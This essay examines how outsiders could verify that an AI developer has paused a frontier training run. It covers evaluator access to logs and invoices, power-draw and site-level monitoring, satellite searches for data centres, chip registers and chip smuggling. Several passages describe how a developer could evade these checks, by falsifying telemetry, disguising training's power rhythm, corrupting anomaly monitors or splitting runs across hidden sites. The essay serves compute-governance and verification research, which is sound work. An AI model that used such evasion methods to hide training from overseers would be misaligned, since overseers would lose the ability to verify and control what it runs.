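The scheduler logs are the most direct evidence, but the developer produces them itself. Invoices help because they come from Amazon and other suppliers. An evaluator could compare the total chip-time in the logs with the total on the invoices.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. A fleet that size supplies about 50 million chip-days over a six-week delay. A reference run started in secret would use 6.8 million chip-days in that time, out of the 14.5 million it needs over its full 90 days. If the evaluator could not match the last 5% of the invoices to logged jobs, about 60,000 chips would be unexplained. In six weeks they could supply 2.5 million chip-days, or 17% of what the full run needs. If the fleet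 had since quadrupled, though, the same 5% would be 238,000 chips, more than the whole run needs, and the evaluator would have to match the records to within about 3%.

This is mostly data analysis, so it does not need a large team. The evaluator could set a threshold of, say, 5,000 chips and ask to see the code and loss curve for every job above it. This access would also help verify the stronger versions of "not training". The evaluator could tell reinforcement learning from serving customers by checking in the code whether the output is used to update the weights. They could also add up the FLOP from the logs and check the total against a ceiling. A claim to have stopped all research towards the next model would still be very hard to confirm, because someone would have to judge the purpose of thousands of small experiments.

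Undeclared compute is the larger gap. Evaluators inside a company can examine the clusters that the company runs and pays for, but its records would not show a cluster that a partner runs and pays for. Nothing inside the company would let evaluators put an upper limit on this undeclared compute, which could be enough for the entire reference run. Deceiving evaluators about the declared fleet would be difficult, because the company would have to falsify logs, invoices and staff records so that they agreed, and rely on its engineers, finance staff and probably its suppliers to stay silent.

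### Gyges's case against METR

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

The main criticism is that METR is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR also has financial ties. It refuses cash but accepts tokens, which Anthropic sells. It also grew out of an organisation that received money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there.

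Gyges adds that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The objection Gyges considers least important is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision that the law requires.

The best reply is METR's record of criticising Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim on other evidence, but pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also disclosed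 the redactions and the dropped compute check. It reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

METR also depends less on any single supporter than it once did. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. For now, the realistic alternative is testing from outside, which would not help verify a delay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests could not detect a training run in progress either, because that run has not yet produced a finished model.

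This record is good evidence that METR is honest, but weaker evidence of how it would act under pressure, because none of its findings was nearly as damaging as a report that Anthropic had lied to competitors and shareholders about its training would be. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges's last objection matters most for a claim about training. A small team can check logs, and friendships matter less when a second person could repeat the calculation. But a company that wanted to start a run in secret could refuse to share the logs. METR could report the refusal, and a company that expelled its evaluators during a declared delay would alarm its rivals. A refusal on grounds of confidentiality would be harder to interpret, because an honest company might refuse for the same reason.

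### What a rival has to take on trust

Even if METR confirmed the delay, a competitor would see only METR's conclusion. Anthropic says it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training information, and those are the records that would prove the delay. Brinsa notes that METR wrote in November that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

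Redaction would weaken a finding about a delay less than it weakened the finding about acceleration. Much of the redacted evidence on acceleration could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers needed to see it to judge METR's interpretation. A delay raises a more factual question, whether any pretraining job above a certain size ran between two dates, and METR could answer it in one sentence that reveals almost nothing confidential. The rival would still have to believe that METR was honest, that it understood the records and that Anthropic had shown it all of them.

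OpenAI has more reason than most to believe METR, because it has let METR in too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one reinforcement learning run, the company's largest so far. METR could learn a great deal about that run and still not know whether OpenAI had carried out another.

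One of OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research would help verify a delay in training. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. An evaluator working under the same rule at Anthropic could ask for a signed statement that no pretraining had begun, and rivals would learn if the company refused.

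An evaluator that examined both companies' records would hold two competitors' secrets, making it an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

A Chinese laboratory would have less reason to trust a nonprofit in Berkeley. It might want to nominate its own evaluator, whom Anthropic would be reluctant to admit. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give the American government the unredacted report, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government.

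### Stronger forms of inspection

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such arrangements. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The top level is meant to be strong enough for international agreements. METR's assessment went deeper than ordinary outside testing, but it was far below that level because it lasted only eleven weeks and relied on records that Anthropic agreed to supply.

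Bank supervisors have the legal power that METR lacks. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The banks pay for this through compulsory fees, which suggests that such payment is tolerable if the inspected company cannot stop paying or choose a different inspector. Examiners generally keep their findings confidential, so other banks also have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, but it comes from an agency that can punish the banks it examines.

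Even large teams of examiners with legal power leave gaps in their coverage. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the London office where traders ran up losses of about $6 billion.

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both declared and undeclared sites. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the designs of their nuclear facilities. Inspectors compare each building with its design during construction and return throughout its life to look for changes. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly check whether the building has room, power and cooling for more chips than the developer has declared, then count a sample of the chips.

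The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997 and which states join voluntarily, lets inspectors visit many locations beyond those with declared nuclear material. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but sometimes only two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The state may shield commercial secrets during the visit, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA will consider concluding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both agreements in force. For other states, its conclusion covers only the material they have declared.

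An embedded evaluator with similar rights could choose a data centre and arrive the next day. Anthropic could not grant that right alone, because it rents almost all its hardware and other companies control most of the buildings. States can also refuse inspections, as North Korea did in 1993 when the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea also announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal did not show what was at the sites, but it alerted other governments, and the IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council. No comparable body would act if an AI developer refused.

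### The White House accord

The American government has begun to press for outside auditors, though not ones with powers like these. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

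None of these commitments mentions training runs, compute or schedules. An auditor might examine training to judge a safety control, but the commitments do not require a company to open its scheduler logs or invoices. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply compute to Anthropic and OpenAI, are not among the six signatories, and neither is any Chinese developer. The accord could help verify a delay only if the companies added training activity to the auditors' remit and let them publish their findings on it.

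## Electricity use and satellite images of data centres

A verifier who checks scheduler logs and invoices relies on records that the developer and its suppliers wrote. Electricity use is harder to falsify, because every operation on a chip uses energy and turns it into heat, and an outsider can measure both without seeing the developer's files. A verifier could meter a known data centre, or search satellite images and building permits for undeclared ones.

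### Total consumption

A developer that cancels a training run can put the chips to other work, so its electricity use may not fall. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which training peaked at about 97% of the available power and inference at about 79%. On those figures, moving the reference run's 225 megawatts of hardware from training to inference would cut peak demand by roughly 40 megawatts. That is about 3% of the roughly 1,400 megawatts that a fleet of a million chips would draw, and a busy week for the developer's products could offset it.

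Energy use is also a poor guide to how much computing was done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip. Most of that 25-fold range comes from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it arranges them. A cheating developer could do its declared work with less energy than the verifier has to allow for, and use the remaining energy for hidden work.

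They derive a limit on how much work a cheat could hide this way. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The hidden work, also as a share of capacity, is at most

β(h) = min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation could use, and b allows for uncertainty about the power that an idle machine draws. γ is how many times faster the chip runs the hidden format than the declared one. The first expression is the energy the cheat can spare, and the second is the capacity that the declared work leaves free.

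Based on their A100 measurements, a cheat could hide the most work when the declared work fills 42% of the machine. The energy limit on hidden work is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. A verifier with a perfect meter and confirmation of the declared work's format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could do in that format. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In tests on real hardware, they hid up to 41% without changing the total energy.

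If the verifier can assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as frontier training probably would, the limit falls to 66%. If it can instead repeat the declared work and observe the chips' clock speed, which no deployable method yet allows, the limit is 34%. Further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the idle power bring it down to 5.9%. A million H100s at full speed could perform 7.7×10^27 operations in 90 days, and the reference run is 6.5% of that. Nobody has shown that the A100 percentages hold for a whole fleet. Even if they did, only the lowest, 5.9%, would rule out the run, and by a narrow margin.

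### Why training makes power swing

The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In each iteration of a large training run, every chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results before any of them can start the next iteration. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can drop close to idle while it communicates. Tens of thousands of chips do this at once, so the site's power demand can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts. In the training job recorded for the paper, most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

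Serving customers produces no such rhythm. Requests arrive at different times and take different amounts of work, so power use mostly rises and falls at different times on different groups of chips.

The reference run would produce a large swing in power. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, puts the drop in an H100's power draw at 80%. An H100 alone can draw about 700 watts, so 161,000 of them would swing by about 90 megawatts. A drop of 30%, the figure Kimpson, Baker and Graham use in a separate simulation of data-centre power, would still give a swing of 34 megawatts.

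Grid operators worry about these swings because turbine shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can make vibrations build up. Choukse and colleagues describe a January 2019 incident in which a faulty power station in Florida set off grid oscillations that stopped only after operators shut the unit down. The fault made the station's power swing by about 200 megawatts, and the researchers warn that large training jobs could cause larger swings.

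### What smoothing does to the evidence

Utilities therefore limit how fast and how far a data centre's demand may change, so honest operators have to smooth out the power swings that a verifier wants to measure. They can do this in software by running throwaway calculations whenever a chip's activity drops. Choukse and colleagues built such a system, called Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in power floor that keeps consumption up during pauses. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, the training job used 10.5% more energy. Operators can also put energy storage in the racks that charges during pauses and discharges while the chips compute. Storage wastes little energy but needs extra equipment.

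These methods remove different amounts of the signal. The GB200's power floor cannot go above 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so swings of up to a fifth of rated power can remain. Storage can do better. The EasyRider power supply turns a drop that takes milliseconds into one that takes thirty seconds or more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar system that the company uses on real training jobs.

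A flat power reading is neither suspicious nor evidence that a site has stopped training, because operators can smooth out the power swings that training causes. If the operator does this with energy storage, the verifier can move the meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still present. That does not help if the operator runs throwaway calculations to keep the chips' own power draw steady. However, a site that only serves customers has little need for either method, so a verifier could reasonably ask why one was in use.

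### Telling training from inference

Researchers published several tests of power-based detection in 2026, using sensors at different distances from the chip. The easiest data to collect come from the chip itself, since Nvidia's chips continuously report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They used the data to build a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

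Over five rounds, the researchers then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The final classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on the disguise used. The hardest disguises, whose designers could study an earlier version of the classifier, cut detection to between 43% and 87%.

The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. If a million chips were all serving customers, about 30,000 would appear to be training at any moment. A hidden run on 161,000 chips should stand out from these false positives, but one on 10,000 might not.

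The main weakness of this method is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings, and could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy.

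Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. With those slowdowns, a developer would need between 224,000 and 524,000 chips to finish the reference run in 90 days. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed inference with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% when they added a check for the brief dip in power at each weight update. LoRA would be a poor way to pretrain a frontier model because it changes so little of the model, but it could be more useful in later training.

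Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that uses recordings of only the operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. The method found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a million probes would raise more than 110,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips.

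The method also depends on the recordings containing only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal, and it then fails with no sign of a problem. The verifier can test the monitor with a known training job, but Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could pass that test and still miss disguised training.

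### A meter for the whole site

A meter on a data centre's main supply would be far more practical than a probe on every chip, but it would have to detect the repeating power pattern of one training run within the whole site's demand. The timing of that pattern also drifts, because each iteration cannot finish until the slowest chip does, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested.

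*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a tone whose frequency changes over time. The method divides a five-minute recording of power use into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without large jumps. A recording is classified as training if its best path scores higher than the best paths from 99% of recordings without a large training run.

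In simulations, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. A simpler search for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utilities usually compare planned and actual demand over intervals of five to fifteen minutes, so ordinary billing data would not show the rhythm.

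Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator could try to disguise the rhythm. Only one family of methods, making the amount of work per iteration very irregular, hid training in a large share of five-minute recordings. The strongest version hid it in 73% of them, but the verifier still caught 87% of runs over a full day. Monitoring for longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

The disguise makes training much less efficient. In an experiment with a very small model, disguised training took 93% more compute to reach the same result. With the same increase, the reference run would need about 311,000 chips instead of 161,000, but nobody knows whether the increase is the same for frontier models.

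These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data, and the inference part of the simulation has not been checked against real measurements. The simulation also leaves out energy storage large enough to flatten the load. The tracker still worked when the pauses were partly filled in, but the smoother on the real cluster removed the pulses completely. A test at a working data centre with smoothing switched on would therefore be much more convincing.

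Even a perfect tracker would only show that something with a regular cycle was running. Permitted training has a regular cycle, and so do some kinds of bulk inference. Anthropic said that its smaller-scale research would continue during its delay, and the tracker would not show which run had been detected or how large it was. The tracker would be better suited to checking a promise that a particular site does no training at all.

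None of these experiments tested reinforcement learning, which overlaps with inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge. Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to look for training methods that synchronise chips less tightly, which would help the grid but weaken the signal.

Power data can also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical measurements to recover a model's architecture and weights, and text that users had typed. A slow meter on the main supply would reveal much less, but the rhythm of the power use depends partly on the model's size and how the developer divides the work among chips, so it could hint at both. Like scheduler logs, the recordings would be safest with an independent evaluator.

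### Finding undeclared sites

Electricity meters are no use at undeclared data centres. Epoch AI searches for large sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then uses commercial satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost, according to its *Methodology*.

Cooling equipment is one of the best clues to electricity use, because modern AI data centres produce so much heat that much of the equipment stands outside or on the roof. Researchers count and measure the cooling units and fans, then estimate how much heat they could remove. That depends on how fast the fans turn, which a photograph doesn't show, and TechSpot reports that estimates can vary by as much as a factor of two as a result. For the reference run's 225 megawatts, the range could be 150 to 300 megawatts. At a site twice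 as large, the uncertainty would be at least as large as the run's entire power use. Permits and company filings can narrow the range, but an operator hiding a training run might not file accurate ones.

The database already includes a site of about the size the reference run would need. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, with capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s. A dedicated site for the reference run would therefore be large enough for this method to find and measure. But the entry lists Google DeepMind only as a speculative user, and a satellite image cannot show whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

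Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced coverage of 13 of the largest American sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. It has continued to update the database, most recently on 23 November 2026, but any site not included could be a gap in monitoring.

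Satellite images also provide evidence slowly. A developer can build a large data centre on empty land and start running it in under two years, which gives a verifier several chances to notice the construction. Installing chips in an existing building is much less visible, and the images would not show a six-week delay in training.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no permission from the developer, so it works even in countries that would never admit an inspector. A rival could also buy most of what it reveals from a satellite company. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six main layers of verification.

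### One site, ten sites or fifty

Developers could make the reference run harder to spot by dividing it among several sites. The last column assumes that each chip's power drops by 80% while the chip communicates.

| Number of sites | Power per site | H100s per site | Power swing per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 MW | 161,000 | 90 MW |
| 10 | 22.5 MW | 16,100 | 9 MW |
| 50 | 4.5 MW | 3,220 | 1.8 MW |

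404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts. If a developer split a training run across ten sites, each would be far below that level. If it used fifty, each could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre, where the extra cooling might go unnoticed. The article also quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal which company uses it.

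Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* is more optimistic, arguing that each site would still be too big to keep secret. It also points out that a few companies own most of the chips and that cloud providers know who rents them. These arguments are persuasive for a few large sites in one country, but less so for fifty small ones or for sites a government helps to hide.

Splitting a training run across sites also gives a verifier more chances to find part of it. A verifier with an independent 20% chance of finding each of ten sites would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a search that misses one 4.5-megawatt site will probably miss the others for the same reason. Finding one of fifty sites would expose only 2% of the run, and the operator could describe that site as a small research cluster.

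### Training across distant sites

Splitting a training run across sites helps a cheat only if the sites can train one model together, which is difficult because of the amount of data they have to exchange. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, a full update is two terabytes, and a fast link of 400 gigabits a second would take 40 seconds to send it. If an iteration takes one second and the chips wait for the transfer after each one, they will be idle 98% of the time.

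Developers can avoid most of that waiting by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of iterations before the groups combine their results. In their experiments with small models, training this way across eight groups worked as well as training with constant communication, and the groups exchanged 500 times less data. In the example above, a 40-second exchange after every 500 iterations would leave the chips idle for 7% of the time. The reference run would then need about 174,000 chips instead of 161,000, and possibly extra training to make up for the less frequent updates.

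Real runs suggest that a loss of this size is plausible. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all of them were in the United States and 83% when they were spread over three continents. But the run used about 6×10^22 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less than the reference run, so it is weak evidence about training at frontier scale.

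The largest companies can instead build faster links. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work on the same training jobs. These projects show that a frontier run does not have to fit in one place, although two sites with a private fibre network are much easier to coordinate than fifty hidden ones.

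Splitting a training run across sites would not remove the rhythm in each site's power use, because the chips there would still exchange data in every iteration. A meter could still detect training at a small site if the verifier knew where to put it. The links between sites would also carry regular bursts of data, which network monitoring might detect.

Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips instead of searching for secret buildings. A developer can split 225 megawatts among sites too small to notice in satellite images, but it still has to obtain at least 161,000 chips.

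## Counting chips and what smuggling reveals about the count

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a verifier could in principle follow each chip from the factory to its rack. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design the chips, TSMC manufactures most of them, and specialist firms build them into servers. A chip register would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would report any sale or move, creating a custody record. If the register were complete, it would show when a developer had collected 161,000 chips, even if they were spread over fifty sites.

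### Shavit's design

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed combining a register of chips with inspections of what they had computed. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments and take a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The firmware would then store a short cryptographic fingerprint of the snapshot where the owner could not alter it. The developer would keep the snapshot itself, along with a transcript of every training run, recording the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

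Inspectors pick chips at random from the register. They confirm each chip's serial number, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold it. They then read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. For every fingerprint, the developer must produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then check that the transcript would have produced those weights, using a method that keeps the data and the model confidential. Because a snapshot is the nearly inevitable result of particular data and settings, Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to invent a false history that fits.

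Inspectors have to handle the chips because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Shavit expects most such attacks to cause damage that an inspector would notice. A developer that did not want inspectors in its data centre could send the servers to a neutral site.

Snapshots would be good evidence that a developer is not pretraining, and they might also help show whether it is doing reinforcement learning. Chips that serve customers keep the same weights day after day, while the weights on chips that produce attempts for reinforcement learning keep changing. Rivals would learn little about the model, since a fingerprint of the weights does not reveal the weights themselves.

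Most of this design has not been built. Some of the security features it needs are already common because they protect chips against hackers, but Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that owners might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Researchers have built prototypes of the step that rechecks declared work. Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to a statement its chief executive submitted to the Senate in December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). No public register tracks AI chips from factory to rack.

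### How many chips an inspector must check

Random checks are effective against frontier training because it uses so many chips. Suppose a developer misuses a fraction f of its chips. Each random check misses them with probability 1 − f, so n checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one misused chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The reference run would use 16% of a million-chip fleet, so 30 checks would have a 99.5% chance of finding one of its chips. If the developer misused only 1% of the fleet, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding a misused chip.

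| Misused chips in a fleet of one million | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 161,000 | 18 | 27 |
| 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of the fleet that the run uses, and hardly at all on the fleet's size. If the fleet grew to four million chips, the reference run would take up 4% of it, and 30 checks would catch it only 71% of the time. The chance would be the same if four companies with a million chips each shared the run equally and the verifier inspected only one of them. To counter such collusion, Shavit proposes treating all the companies' chips as one fleet and sampling from the whole.

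Shavit's version of the formula also allows for chips that have not yet recorded a snapshot. If the firmware takes r snapshots a day on average, a chip that has trained for T days has recorded at least one with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rT)

and f × q replaces f in the first formula. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days. After 30 days of training, q is 95%, and 30 checks would still catch the reference run 99.3% of the time. After only a week, q is 50%, and the same checks would catch it 92% of the time.

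Checking chips would be manageable even worldwide. Shavit assumes that a cheat gets the full rated speed out of every chip and spreads the run over a year, so it needs fewer chips at once. On those assumptions, about 1,500 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching the reference run in a world stock of ten million H100s. Catching much smaller runs of 10^25 FLOP, among ten million chips three times as fast, would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

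These figures hold only if each check reveals what the chip computed. An inspector who can read only a serial number learns that the chip exists and where it is, but could inspect every chip in the reference run without noticing anything wrong.

The chip must also be on the register. If all 161,000 of the run's chips are missing from it, f is zero among the chips an inspector can pick, and no number of checks will find the run. Exemptions can leave the same gap. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, such as those used in education or climate modelling, until there is a reliable way to tell such work from large-scale training. If the exemption covered 16% of a million-chip fleet, it could hide the entire reference run.

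### Smuggling as a test of completeness

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a register might miss. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its government therefore has strong reasons to find out where the chips go, but it has still lost track of a great many.

The best recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about four times the reference run's 161,000 chips, and even the low end is nearly twice as many. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 were smuggled in 2024, about enough for one reference run, and 480,000 in 2025.

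Epoch AI combined two calculations to estimate how many chips had been smuggled. For the first, it started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced that number to account for errors, and added an allowance for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese resellers by the amount each might sell, which gave 700,000.

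The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both calculations rely on press investigations and may count some of the same chips. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. The reseller calculation also uses an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

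The median of 660,000 is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute. If a register covered the other 97%, the chips missing from it could still supply four reference runs. The register would have to cover more than 99.3% to leave too few chips for even one.

However, no single buyer has all the smuggled chips. Reporters found many small sellers, some handling dozens of chips a month, and one vendor described typical orders of 200 to 300. Training a frontier model would require gathering far more chips than that and connecting them in large clusters.

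Customs records offer a separate check on chip counts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A verifier can compare these records without entering a data centre, but the comparison does not identify the chips or their owners.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

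Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through an intermediary. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 88% of what the reference run needs. Prosecutors allege that most of the intermediary's orders went to China, but the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers there. In October 2026, a consultant to Supermicro pleaded guilty to a role in the scheme, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*.

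The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public. Prosecutors say the intermediary could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. A register that listed racks as well as owners might have exposed this earlier by showing that the company had thousands of chips and nowhere to install them.

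The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 amount to roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than two-thirds of the reference run. A verifier with a custody record would likewise subtract the chips inspectors found from the chips delivered. The difference does not show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

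Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the October arrest of a technology company owner, who has not been convicted.

Inspections have not always stopped smugglers. One broker told journalists about a $120 million order for 2,400 chips that was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation. The staff were checking that the equipment worked properly, not whether it was legal. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a House committee in 2025, cites reports that smugglers with advance notice of an inspection had deceived inspectors about which servers were present. Inspectors therefore need to arrive at short notice and be able to identify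 chips without relying on their labels.

### Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

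McGuire (2026) recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and that he answered evasively without giving a number. Huang said he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not be held accountable for where Nvidia's customers resold them. In his written statement, he concluded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

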